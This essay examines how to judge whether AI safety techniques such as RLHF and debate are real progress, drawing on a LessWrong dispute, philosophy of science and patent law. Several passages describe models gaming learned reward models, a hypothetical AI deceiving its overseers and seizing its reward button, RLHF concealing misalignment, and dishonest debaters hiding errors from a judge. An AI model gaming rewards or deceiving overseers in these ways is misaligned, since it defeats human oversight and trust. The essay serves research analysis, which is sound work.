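# How to judge whether a safety technique is real progress in AI alignment

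## The question, and the dispute over RLHF that posed it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is very capable and nobody is supervising it. A safety technique is a way of training, testing or inspecting a model that should make it less likely to cause harm. Researchers have produced many safety techniques but disagree about which count as progress. Some look for a new idea, while others credit the engineering that makes an old idea work or ask how hard developers can push a system before the technique fails.

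Much of this disagreement became public in debates about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to turn its language models into ChatGPT. People who broadly agreed about how RLHF works disagreed about whether it was an advance at all.

### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and training adjusts the system to earn higher scores. The reward function for Go is easy to write because a win can score 1 and a loss 0. Nobody knows how to write a reward function for a good joke or a fair summary of an article, so RLHF learns one from people's judgements.

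Developers begin by collecting comparisons. The model gives two answers to the same prompt, and a paid rater picks the better one. From many thousands of these choices the developers fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The usual fit treats the gap between two scores as a prediction of what the rater will choose:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

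If A scores one point higher, the rater should prefer it about 73 percent of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88 percent. In the last step, developers train the original model against the reward model. The original model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

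The score in that last step is a statistical guess at what a rater would have preferred, not a human's judgment. The rater's preference is itself only a rough guide to what is true or useful. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the fact that nobody has a universally good reward function for chatbots, so the whole procedure has to rely on a proxy. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Lambert writes "The reward is a proxy" in his lecture slides when he applies the law to RLHF.

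The trouble arrives sooner under greater optimization pressure, which is how hard developers push a system to score well on a measure. Longer training and more capable systems both raise the pressure. A model under light pressure mostly raises its score by giving better answers, but under heavy pressure it finds answers that the reward model overrates. In remarks that Willison (2024) posted on his weblog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that developers can't run RLHF for very long because the model quickly learns to game the reward model.

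Following the dispute also requires the distinction between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means finding a reward function that captures what people want. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective rather than something else that happened to earn reward during training. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarizes an essay in which the researcher Alex Turner criticizes the strategy behind this division. In that strategy, developers capture what they want in a loss function (a score that training drives down), train the AI on it, and get the AI to pursue only that objective. Turner argues that every step introduces either a serious but avoidable difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

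### The exchange on LessWrong

Late in 2022 someone asked on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place, "Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment?" The questioner had to give a presentation on RLHF the next day and could not understand why the community was so divided about it. They estimated that RLHF solved 80 percent of outer alignment. The remaining problems included tasks where humans do not know the right answer, and Goodhart's law. The usual example of Goodhart's law was a simulated robot hand that learned to wriggle in front of a ball so that raters thought it had caught the ball. The questioner found this example weak because anyone watching the clip could see that the hand had missed.

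One commenter, here called the sceptic, saw no advance in RLHF. The sceptic described it as ordinary reinforcement learning that gives a human a reward button but leaves out the important part, which is when the human should press it. Ten years earlier, when people began to discuss outer alignment under other names, they used reinforcement learning as their standard example of why the problem was hard. The sceptic thought that offering it as the solution amounted to declaring that the problem had never existed.

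A second commenter, the defender, asked for sources. Early writers might have meant that nobody can write down a reward function that captures human values, or that nobody can specify rewards correctly by any method. The difference matters because RLHF directly answers the narrower claim by learning the reward function, so nobody has to write it.

The sceptic cited two passages by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk. In one, an AI learns a concept from labelled pictures, with smiling people as the positive examples. Yudkowsky argued that even a million such pictures would not ensure that the concept excludes tiny molecular smiley faces, and that a powerful AI pursuing it might fill the galaxy with these faces. This AI learns its target from examples, so the worry was never confined to hand-written rewards. In the other passage, an AI is trained with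 a reward button, which works well while the AI cannot outwit its overseers. Later the button gives the AI a motive to assure them that the training succeeded, and later still the AI converts all available matter into reward-button circuitry.

If Yudkowsky was right about the button, human-given reward should appear to work on weak systems, so the good behaviour of the models of 2022 is no evidence against him. But his argument is also very hard to test on current systems, because it predicts success now and disaster later.

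The defender accepted the sources, then suggested that the two of them disagreed about how principled a method has to be before it counts as progress. The defender argued that RLHF produces rewards that can be optimized further than previous reward functions before the results go wrong, and concluded, "Insofar as that's a key metric we care about, it counts as progress."

The sceptic objected to the word "previous". The term reinforcement comes from animal training, where a person hands over the food, so the sceptic argued that human-given reward is among the oldest ideas in the subject and nothing came before it. The sceptic also wrote of feeling gaslit by people who presented RLHF as novel. The defender had meant the reward functions that researchers had been using: scores for StarCraft, Go and Atari games, and, in more complex environments, rewards for curiosity (seeking out the unfamiliar)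 or empowerment (keeping many options open). The defender said that none of these would hold up under much optimisation pressure, except in domains too simple for anything bad to happen.

The sceptic has the better case on the history, but the defender's claim doesn't depend on it, because the claim compares how well reward functions perform. The exception the defender allowed is more of a problem. A Go program can train against its win-or-lose reward far past human level without the reward misleading it, because winning is the actual goal. In the remarks Willison posted, Karpathy drew the same contrast between winning a game and producing what looks good to humans. RLHF therefore beats earlier reward functions only on tasks where those were also stand-ins for the real goal.

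One commenter said RLHF had solved the "backflip alignment problem", since it is hard to write a reward function that gets a simulated robot to do a graceful backflip but fairly easy to teach it one by comparing clips. The reply was that, by this definition, every gain in capability solves an alignment problem, and a bigger model solves the problem of getting a model to pretend to be Barack Obama. Another commenter pointed out that behaviour which looks good to an evaluator during training may not be safe to pursue without limit, and that reward models contain errors which even simple optimization can exploit. The questioner replied that raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an RLHF-trained OpenAI model, to those of a model fine-tuned without RLHF. Both are probably right, because the ratings reflect the amount of optimization OpenAI applied and the objection is about much more.

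The longest argument was about labour. The sceptic had described RLHF in practice as hiring crowd workers to think about a task for a few seconds. A researcher who helped build WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web and citing what it found, called this false. Most WebGPT raters had at least an undergraduate degree. They worked from a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial that the team checked by hand, and spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison, with the model's citations to help them. The researcher estimated that going from a few seconds of crowd work to this standard took about a third of the project's total effort, or two thirds counting the work on citations. The researcher thought most of the challenge of RLHF was getting people to reward the right thing at sufficient scale.

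The sceptic apologized for saying "seconds" and changed it to "minutes". The sceptic put the error at two orders of magnitude, yet correcting it hardly changed the conclusion, which makes sense if the sceptic was never measuring effort. Earlier in the thread, the sceptic had granted that the engineering needed to run RLHF on the largest modern systems was "in some sense an advance", but said it left the overall dynamics unchanged and did substantial harm. The sceptic did accept another proposal, debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, as real progress, though not as the solution to a large part of the problem.

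### Three criteria and a threshold

The people in this thread used different tests for progress. One was conceptual novelty, by which a technique is progress if it contains an idea new to the field. The sceptic thought debate passed this test and RLHF failed it. The WebGPT researcher defended feasibility engineering, which makes a known idea practical at a useful scale and cost. The defender's test was optimization tolerance, or how much optimization pressure a measure or technique withstands before real results get worse.

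Someone could consistently hold that RLHF contains no new idea, took impressive engineering, and tolerates somewhat more pressure than earlier methods. Much of the dispute disappears once the tests behind these claims are separated. Near the end of the argument over raters, the sceptic similarly called that disagreement mostly semantic and guessed that both sides expected poorly informed raters to be inadequate in the long run.

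The remaining complaint, about overall dynamics, is closer to asking whether the technique has changed things enough to matter. Its novelty doesn't answer that, because even a very old idea could change how the problem behaves if pushed far enough, and a new idea could fail to.

The defender arrived at the same question. The defender expected better RLHF and techniques like debate to keep increasing how much optimization reward functions can withstand, and the sceptic would probably agree. The main crux was whether these gains would be anywhere near enough to automate most alignment research.

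That is one particular choice of goal. OpenAI had planned to build an AI assistant and use it for alignment research. Under a plan like that, human-supervised training only has to hold until AI systems can do most of the work of finding something better, not all the way to superintelligence. Suppose, with invented units, that hand-written rewards fail at a pressure of 10, RLHF fails at 20, and useful research assistants need training that holds at 25. RLHF has then covered most of the distance. If they need 1,000, the same doubling is still real but almost useless as a route to that goal. Neither speaker estimated the pressure at which RLHF fails or the pressure it would have to withstand to produce useful assistants.

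There is some reason to fear that the requirement is high, because an alignment proposal can persuade an expert and still be wrong. That puts alignment research among the tasks the questioner set aside at the start, where humans do not know the right answer and their feedback is least reliable. How much this matters depends on how much of the research people can check.

### Why the verdict matters

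Few people worked on alignment in this period. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people working on machine-learning capabilities, and counted about seven on OpenAI's scalable alignment team. It also criticized many in the field for working on techniques that might succeed now but would predictably fail for superhuman systems. A funder who agrees with that criticism will pass over a proposal to collect better comparisons, but one who thinks that tolerance accumulates and that the finish line is near may well fund it.

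RLHF makes products better, so companies have their own reasons to develop it, and a safety researcher who chooses to work on it may add little that would not have happened anyway. However, debate and several other proposals also train models on expensive human judgements, and nobody could test them properly until that kind of training worked.

The work may also have downsides. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, one critic estimated its effect at something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. A researcher who had led early RLHF work at OpenAI replied that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would sooner or later have noticed what language models could do. If the critic is right, a technique could pass all three tests and still leave the world worse off.

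A mistaken verdict on a safety technique could do the most damage when a company is deciding whether to deploy a model. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, a 2024 LessWrong post, disputes the view that RLHF has shown alignment is tractable, and argues that the method makes matters worse by advancing AI while hiding misalignment. "Worst possible" is hard to defend, since developers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak overseers, and study what goes wrong. But the worry about concealment does not depend on that claim. RLHF trains a model to produce what raters approve of, so a company that treats their approval as proof of safety is relying on the same measure that training optimized.

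## Deciding which kind of progress is being claimed

A safety technique can add to what researchers know or to what they can do, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other. Suppose a team finds a pattern of activity inside a language model that appears when the model lies. The finding is a claim about how the model works, and it is wrong if the pattern actually tracks something else, such as uncertainty. The team can also use the pattern as a lie detector, which should be judged by how many lies it catches and how many honest answers it wrongly flags. The detector could catch most lies even if the team misunderstands why it works. The team could also be right about the pattern but have a useless detector, because reading the pattern takes too long.

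A judge should first ask what the developers would have to take back if their explanation proved false. If they would have to take back everything, they were claiming knowledge. If the technique would still work and they would mind only a little, they were offering a tool. Developers mostly offer RLHF as a tool. But "RLHF shows that alignment is tractable" is a claim to knowledge, and user satisfaction can't establish it, however widespread.

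Philosophers have written separately about progress in science and progress in technology. The literature on scientific progress is much larger, and it is relevant to any safety technique that comes with a theory.

### Getting closer to the truth

Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* compares four accounts of what makes a change in science an improvement, and begins with theories of the atom. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. J.J. Thomson put electrons inside them, Ernest Rutherford added a nucleus, Niels Bohr restricted the electrons' energies to fixed steps, and Erwin Schrödinger gave a fully quantum-mechanical theory. Most people would call every step an improvement, yet every theory before Schrödinger's was false, and his may be too. Progress therefore can't just mean replacing false theories with true ones. Current theories of why AI models deceive people are probably wrong in places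 too, but alignment researchers still need grounds for preferring one theory to another.

Karl Popper's answer was that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Popper's definition of closeness failed, because critics showed in 1974 that it could not rank two false theories, which was the main thing anyone needed it for. Ilkka Niiniluoto, who has done most to develop the truthlikeness account since, measures how similar the world a theory describes is to the actual one. The measure gives a number between 0 and 1, Tr(T, C\*), where T is the theory and C\* is the complete truth. Replacing T with T′ is progress when

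Tr(T, C\*) < Tr(T′, C\*)

Nobody knows C\*, so scientists have to work with an estimate. They take each possibility Cᵢ about what the world is like, ask how truthlike the theory would be if Cᵢ were so, and weight the answer by how probable their evidence E makes Cᵢ:

ExTr(T, E) = Σ Pr(Cᵢ | E) × Tr(T, Cᵢ)

Real progress can differ from estimated progress, and every verdict on an alignment theory is an estimate. Suppose a model deceives its users in 10 percent of certain conversations, an old theory implies a rate of 2 percent, and a new theory implies 8 percent. If truthlikeness is 1 minus the error, the old theory scores 0.92 and the new one 0.98, so the change is progress. But suppose the tests so far make it 70 percent likely that the true rate is 2 percent and 30 percent likely that it is 10 percent. The expected scores are then 0.976 for the old theory and 0.952 for the new one, so a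 judge who reasons perfectly well will call the change a step backwards.

The main objection to the account comes from the philosopher David Miller, who argued that truthlikeness depends on the language used to state a theory. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Ann forecasts cold, rainy and windy, and Ben forecasts cold, dry and still, so Ann has made one error and Ben three. The same weather can be described with two new words in place of "rainy" and "windy". Weather is "matched" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "paired" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. The truth is now hot, matched and paired. Ann's forecast becomes cold, unmatched and unpaired, with three errors, and Ben's becomes cold, matched and paired, with one.

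The new words look like a cheat, but it is hard to state a rule that bans them and still lets scientists invent useful concepts. This problem matters more in alignment than in a mature science, where it may concern only philosophers. Alignment researchers still disagree about whether lying, flattery and honest error are separate problems or aspects of one problem, and the choice affects which of two theories looks closer to the truth.

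### Solving problems, including some that do not exist

Thomas Kuhn doubted that anyone could compare the truth of theories across the largest changes in science, and judged progress by the problems scientists can solve. In what he called normal science, researchers share a paradigm, a set of assumptions about what exists, which questions matter and what an answer looks like. They spend their careers on the puzzles it leaves open. In a scientific revolution, they replace the paradigm.

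Normal science accumulates solutions to problems. According to Niiniluoto's *Scientific Progress* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn held that scientists keep "a relatively large part" of their old ability to solve problems after a revolution, but some of what they had solved stops being relevant or even meaningful. Philosophers call these cases Kuhn-losses, and alignment may have had a few. Early writers often reasoned about an agent with an explicit utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, and it is unclear what their results imply for a language model for which nobody wrote such a function.

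Kuhn regarded normal science as progress, and most science is normal. Crediting only techniques that overturn the field's assumptions therefore holds alignment to a standard that physics doesn't meet in most years. The sceptic in the RLHF exchange complained that engineering had left the overall dynamics unchanged, which would be true of almost any good piece of normal science. The complaint is a good objection only if the paradigm is a dead end. The sceptic may well have believed that it was, but that claim needs its own argument.

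Larry Laudan turned Kuhn's idea into a way to weigh a theory's successes against its failures. A theory gets credit for the empirical problems it solves, such as why hydrogen gives off radiation only at certain wavelengths, which Bohr's theory could explain and Rutherford's could not. It loses credit for anomalies, which are problems that it fails to solve and a rival solves, and for conceptual problems, such as a contradiction inside the theory or a clash with another accepted theory. More important problems count for more, and progress is an increase in net credit.

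Problems are hard to count. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, working out the orbit of Mars from Newton's mechanics looks like one solved problem, but the same calculation answers infinitely many questions about where Mars will be at a given time. Anomalies are also hard to apply to alignment, because a problem counts as an anomaly for one approach only if a rival has solved it. If no technique can yet supervise a system on work that no human can check, that problem is not an anomaly for any of them. A field could therefore score well on this measure even though its hardest problem was never counted.

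Dellsén recounts the best-known objection to Laudan's account, made by Alexander Bird. The fourteenth-century scholar Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If he had adopted a theory of why it does, and the theory had met every standard of the day, this would be progress on Laudan's account, because the researchers' own tradition determines what counts as a problem or a solution. But goat's blood does not split diamonds, and a false explanation of something that doesn't happen doesn't improve science.

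Laudan thought it was a merit that his standard of progress didn't require theories to be true. Scientists have believed many false theories, and no one can check directly whether a theory is true, so he wanted a standard that people could actually apply. That is a fair reason to distrust claims of truth about atoms or gravity, but a weak defence of Oresme, who could have tested his belief with some blood and a diamond.

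In a hypothetical alignment version of Oresme's problem, a laboratory reports that models lie less when their instructions include a proverb about honesty. Other groups publish competing explanations, and the field accepts one that fits all the results. Then somebody repeats the original test with ten times as many questions and finds that the proverb makes no difference. The accepted explanation met the field's standards but solved nothing, because there was no effect to explain. Researchers can avoid this by establishing that an effect exists, preferably by a method that does not assume the explanation, before they credit anyone with explaining it.

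Future problems are harder to classify. Yudkowsky predicted that a sufficiently capable AI would take control of its own reward button, and the fact that this disaster hasn't happened doesn't show that the problem is imaginary. Anyone could have tested Oresme's claim about goat's blood on the spot, but a claim about systems nobody has built may be true and still be untestable for years. A judge can say only that a technique aimed at such a problem would be progress if the problem is real, and estimate how likely that is.

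Laudan's account also allows an easier kind of progress, in which researchers drop a problem after deciding it was never genuine. If Alex Turner is right that nobody needs a reward function capturing everything people want, then giving up the search for one is a real gain. But the sceptic accused RLHF's admirers of much the same move. The two cases look alike by Laudan's standard, because in each the researchers count one fewer unsolved problem. To tell them apart, a judge has to ask whether the problem is real, which brings back the question of truth.

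### Knowing and understanding

Bird's *What is Scientific Progress?* (2007) argues that scientific progress is the accumulation of knowledge. Knowledge requires adequate grounds as well as true belief. Bird's main example is René Blondlot, a French physicist who announced the discovery of "N-rays" based on observations known at the time to be unreliable. N-rays do not exist, but Bird holds that even if they did, Blondlot would have made no progress, because he would have been right only by luck.

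Requiring that beliefs be justified as well as true is an attractive standard for safety work. If a company releases a harmless model after a worthless test, its belief that the model is harmless is true, but it has no better way of judging the next one. Yet the standard may be too strict for early-stage research. In *What scientific progress is not*, Rowbottom (2010) argued against Bird that a change in scientific belief can be progress without justification, and that false beliefs can help bring about progress.

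The sequence of atomic theories is also a problem for Bird, since nobody can know a false theory to be true. Bird answers that scientists can know a weaker claim that follows from the theory, such as that it is approximately right. In a 2011 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002), Niiniluoto replied that scientists usually state their theories exactly and don't know at the time how wide a margin of error would make them true. Some good theories also replaced ones that were not even roughly right. For example, astronomers after Copernicus did not go on believing that Ptolemy's theory was approximately true.

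Dellsén himself proposes defining scientific progress by understanding rather than knowledge. Science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world than before, whether or not they yet have good grounds for the theory they use. In 1905 Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, with a theory of heat that was still highly speculative. Dellsén counts this as progress at once, whereas on Bird's account it seems not to count until the evidence came in. Conversely, researchers who learned that births outside Berlin's hospitals rise and fall with the number of storks around the city would gain knowledge without understanding anything better.

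Dellsén, in *The Noetic Approach*, later spelled out what there is to grasp. To understand something is to have an accurate and reasonably complete model of what it depends on and what it does not. Christiaan Huygens found that the period of a simple pendulum is roughly

T ≈ 2π√(L/g)

where L is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. Anyone who grasps this knows that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing, and that its weight makes no difference. Dellsén also requires that the information be public, so that the relevant people can use it. By that test, a laboratory that understands its own model better and keeps the finding to itself has not yet made scientific progress.

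Bird takes understanding to be knowledge of causes. If so, Dellsén has identified an especially valuable part of Bird's account rather than a rival to it. Bakshi raises a different objection in *on scientific progress*, pointing to the machine-learning systems that physicists at the Large Hadron Collider use to pick out interesting collisions from millions every second. These systems are indispensable but opaque. Dellsén could answer that the systems help physicists understand particles better, even if physicists don't understand the systems. That answer works for physics but is less helpful in alignment, where the opaque system is itself the object of study.

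### Progress in tools

On all four accounts, progress is an improvement in theories, beliefs or understanding, and new techniques count only indirectly. The usual way to include them is to distinguish constituting progress from promoting it. A change constitutes progress if it is an improvement whatever happens afterwards, and it promotes progress if its value lies in what it makes possible later. Most safety techniques would count as promoting progress. RLHF, for example, did so by making debate testable.

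Bakshi thinks this understates the value of techniques. About eighty of the hundred most cited scientific papers are purely about methods, and the most cited describes a way to measure the protein in a solution. If promotion counts, it is also hard to say what should be excluded. A peace treaty frees money for research, so the defeat of Robert E. Lee's army would count as progress in science. Bird responds by counting techniques such as X-ray crystallography, which connect directly to the goal of knowledge, and excluding things like research grants, which connect to it indirectly. Bakshi replies that nobody has defined "directly" without circularity.

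A judge can avoid this argument for safety techniques. If a technique's main purpose is to make a system behave well, the judge can assess it as technology without deciding how much it adds to science.

Quintanilla (1998), in *Technical Systems and Technical Progress*, offers an account built for that purpose. The thing to assess is a technical system, which includes the people who use a device as well as the device. A washing machine, the dirty clothes, the water, the soap and the person who picks the programme form one system. Each system has a set of objectives, O, which are the states of affairs its users intend, and a set of results, R, which are the states of affairs it actually produces. Quintanilla defines effectiveness as the share of the objectives that the system achieves:

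F = |O∩R| / |O|

Here O∩R is everything that is both intended and achieved, and the bars mean "the number of items in". Efficiency also takes account of results that nobody wanted:

E = |O∩R| / |O∪R|

O∪R is everything intended or achieved, so each unwanted result makes the denominator larger. Quintanilla's example of high effectiveness with low efficiency is killing flies with sledgehammers. *Biónica* (Miralles and Giuliano, 2008), a comparison of natural and artificial design, adds another measure, fit, which is the share of results that were intended (|O∩R| / |R|). In machine learning, effectiveness is called recall, fit is called precision, and efficiency is called the Jaccard index.

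In a hypothetical case, developers want a model to refuse 100 kinds of harmful request and answer everything else. Version A refuses 90 of the harmful kinds and 30 harmless kinds. Version B refuses 88 of the harmful kinds and 2 harmless kinds.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful kinds refused, out of 100 | 90 | 88 |
| Harmless kinds refused | 30 | 2 |
| Effectiveness, F | 90/100 = 0.90 | 88/100 = 0.88 |
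| Efficiency, E | 90/130 = 0.69 | 88/102 = 0.86 |
| Fit | 90/120 = 0.75 | 88/90 = 0.98 |

Version A is more effective, and version B is much more efficient. A developer could present either one as an advance on the other by publishing only the measure on which it does better, without misreporting a number. Effectiveness alone is also very easy to raise. A model that refuses every request has a perfect effectiveness of 1.00, but if there are 900 harmless kinds of request, its efficiency is only 0.10.

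Now suppose a different customer runs a homework service for young children and wants the model to refuse those 30 harmless kinds of request too, perhaps because they concern alcohol or gambling. B's two extra refusals are among the 30. There are now 130 objectives. Version A meets 120 of them and does nothing unwanted, so it scores 0.92 on both measures, while version B meets 90 and scores 0.69 on both. The verdict on efficiency has reversed, though neither model has changed, because it depends on a decision about what the model is for. No measurement of the model could have settled that decision.

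Quintanilla accepts this. Users may care differently about saving water and getting shirts white, but they can agree on how much water a washing machine uses and how white the shirts are. Efficiency is therefore objective once the goals are set. Setting them is a moral, economic and social matter, so Quintanilla says a theory of technological progress can't avoid questions of value, while a theory of scientific progress can. Similarly, De Cózar-Escalante writes in *Efficiency* that it always makes sense to ask whether something efficient is good, and that people have pursued terrible goals very efficiently.

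León Olivé, whose criticism Miralles and Giuliano report, doubts that even the results are neutral. People with different interests notice and count different consequences, so they may not agree on a single set R. In the refusal example, someone might count version A's 30 unwanted refusals as three broad kinds and B's two as one. A's efficiency then rises to 90/103 and B's to 88/101, both about 0.87, so B no longer leads. The arithmetic also gives every item equal weight, although failing to refuse a request for help with a nerve agent is far worse than failing to refuse one for a cruel joke. The measures can still be useful, but a judge should see the lists behind a score before comparing it with another, whatever their view on whether alignment should have numerical targets.

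Quintanilla counts innovation as a further dimension of technological progress. Besides making a system better at its existing job, people can extend technical control to parts of reality that were previously outside it, as RLHF did for tasks such as telling a good joke. Quintanilla suggests measuring innovation by the distance between the initial state and the state the users intend, and combining it with efficiency in a single function, but does not give the function.

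### How the accounts fit the three criteria

None of the four accounts of scientific progress counts conceptual novelty as progress in itself, though novelty has something in common with Dellsén's account, because a new idea often lets people explain what they could not explain before. A new idea can be false and useless, and a careful repeat of an old experiment can be progress on Bird's account if it turns a guess into knowledge. Innovation in Quintanilla's sense doesn't require a new idea either. It concerns how far a technique reaches, so applying a very old idea to a new class of tasks counts. The defender of RLHF could therefore accept the sceptic's whole history of the reward button and still claim an innovation.

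Feasibility engineering belongs with technology, and efficiency is its natural measure. The fit is loose because Quintanilla's E leaves out money and labour unless the judge counts them as unwanted results. For example, the time WebGPT's raters spent affects the score only if the judge includes it in R. The accounts of scientific progress fit feasibility engineering less well. Bakshi observes that engineers knew how to make niobium-titanium magnets long before anyone built the thousands that the Large Hadron Collider needed. Bakshi thinks building them added no knowledge of how to make such magnets, but physicists could not have detected the Higgs boson in 2012 without them.

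Optimization tolerance has no real counterpart in any of these accounts. F and E describe a system under one set of conditions, whereas tolerance concerns how the results change as developers optimize harder. Two reward models could be equally effective today and differ widely after another week of training. One could make the results depend on the optimization pressure, p, so that F(p) = |O∩R(p)| / |O|, and find the p at which the value begins to fall. But that would describe tolerance only at pressures somebody had already tried. To judge tolerance at untried pressures, one needs something more like Dellsén's understanding, which covers cases nobody has observed. Huygens' formula, for example, gives the period of a pendulum that nobody has built. Similarly, a researcher who knew what a reward model's errors depend on could predict where training against it would go wrong before anyone had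 trained that far.

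## Testing whether the idea is new

The sceptic in the RLHF exchange claimed that RLHF contained no new idea but that debate did. These are claims about history, so anyone can check them against the record. Patent offices have long checked claims like these.

### What patent law asks

To be patented in the United States, an invention must be new, useful and non-obvious. Examiners test newness against the prior art, which is roughly everything the public could already have found, such as earlier patents, articles and products on sale. This test is easy to pass because an invention normally fails only if a single earlier source contains every element of it, so changing one part can be enough to pass.

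Non-obviousness is harder. In *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851), the Supreme Court rejected a patent on clay doorknobs because people already made knobs from wood and metal, and changing the material took no more than an ordinary mechanic's skill. Congress added non-obviousness to the patent statute in 1952. The leading case on how to apply it is the Supreme Court's *Graham v. John Deere Co.* (1966), about a clamp that let a plough's shank give way when it hit a rock.

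Every part of the clamp was old. One appeals court upheld the patent because the combination produced an "old result in a cheaper and otherwise more advantageous way", while another struck it down because it produced no new result. The Supreme Court decided that both had used the wrong test. It held the patent invalid because the new arrangement would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field.

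According to UNCTAD's *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (2020), a United Nations trade body's summary of the ruling, courts must establish what the prior art contained, how the invention differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary worker in the field was. They can also consider indirect signs: commercial success, a long-felt but unmet need, and the failure of others to solve the problem. These signs help guard against hindsight bias, since most inventions look obvious once explained. Commercial success is probably the weakest sign. A product may sell because of its price or advertising, so courts ask for evidence that it sold because of the patented feature.

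Patent lawyers also separate conception, which is forming a definite idea of the whole working invention, from reduction to practice, which is building it and showing that it works. Until 2013, an American who conceived an invention first and kept working on it could win a patent dispute with another American who built it first. Stating a goal doesn't count as conception, so somebody who said in 1990 that computers should learn what people want had not conceived RLHF.

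### RLHF against its prior art

Every element of RLHF is old, and the animal training and reward button that the sceptic mentioned are only part of its history. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built TAMER, in which a person watched a program play Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the moves it expected the person to approve of most. In 2011 Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had an expert pick the better of two behaviours, fitted a scoring function to the choices, and used it to find better behaviours. The formula that turns the gap between two scores into a probability dates from 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Most histories of RLHF begin with experiments in 2017, which added deep neural networks and needed only a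 modest amount of human time.

RLHF on a large language model passes the narrow test, because no earlier source contains that exact combination. It probably fails on obviousness. There was a long-felt need, since people had worried for years about how to specify rewards, but there is little sign that skilled teams had tried the idea on large language models and failed. Mostly they had lacked models worth training this way. ChatGPT was an enormous commercial success, but if supervised training on good dialogues would have done nearly as well, as one of RLHF's developers argued, we can learn little about RLHF from that success.

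The sceptic reasoned much like the court that required Graham's clamp to produce a new result, while the defender reasoned like the court that accepted an old result achieved in a better way.

### What debate added

Debate addresses scalable oversight, which *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes as the problem of correctly rewarding an AI system when people cannot efficiently judge the justification for what it did. The questioner on LessWrong had listed scalable oversight among the problems that RLHF leaves unsolved.

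*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judges which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. In the paper's example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every fact about both places, because the debaters pick out the line of argument that matters. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues say can only be tested case by case.

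They supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Let H be a polynomial-time judge that answers yes or no, and q the question. If one system proposes an answer x and the judge checks it, the system can establish anything of the form

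∃x H(q, x)

which means "there is an x that the judge accepts". This is NP, and it corresponds to RLHF. If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

or "there is an x that the judge accepts whatever the reply". Each further round adds another layer. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

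For example, suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are actually six. She has to split her count, so she says four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. The first number is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then says one of the three is from 8 to 11 and two are from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the count from 12 to 15. After two more challenges, Alice is committed to saying that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For numbers up to 2^200, about 200 challenges are enough, whereas the best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite needs around 2^100 steps.

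*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge needs to inspect only about 23 bits of a debate over a calculation that a circuit of a million logic gates could perform. But these results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, can challenge the right half only if he knows the true counts.

Debate has prior art too. Theorists described its alternating structure in 1981, in work on alternating Turing machines, and by 1997 they had studied competing provers before a weak verifier. Courtrooms used a similar structure long before that. Irving and colleagues turned it into a way of training AI systems. Unlike earlier training methods, theirs was meant to reward answers that the judge could not have checked alone. The sceptic's ranking of debate above RLHF therefore holds up, although debate is also a new combination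 of old parts.

### A flaw in the idea, and the repairs

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that nobody could find. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two unknown primes. The honest debater shows that it has prime factors by using a test that can tell a number is composite without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who always knew which one could factor RSA-2048. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct proof,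 and the judge can't easily tell the two situations apart. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge would see through this particular example, but they found no such giveaway in the physics arguments. They concluded that their original hope for debate had been "overly optimistic".

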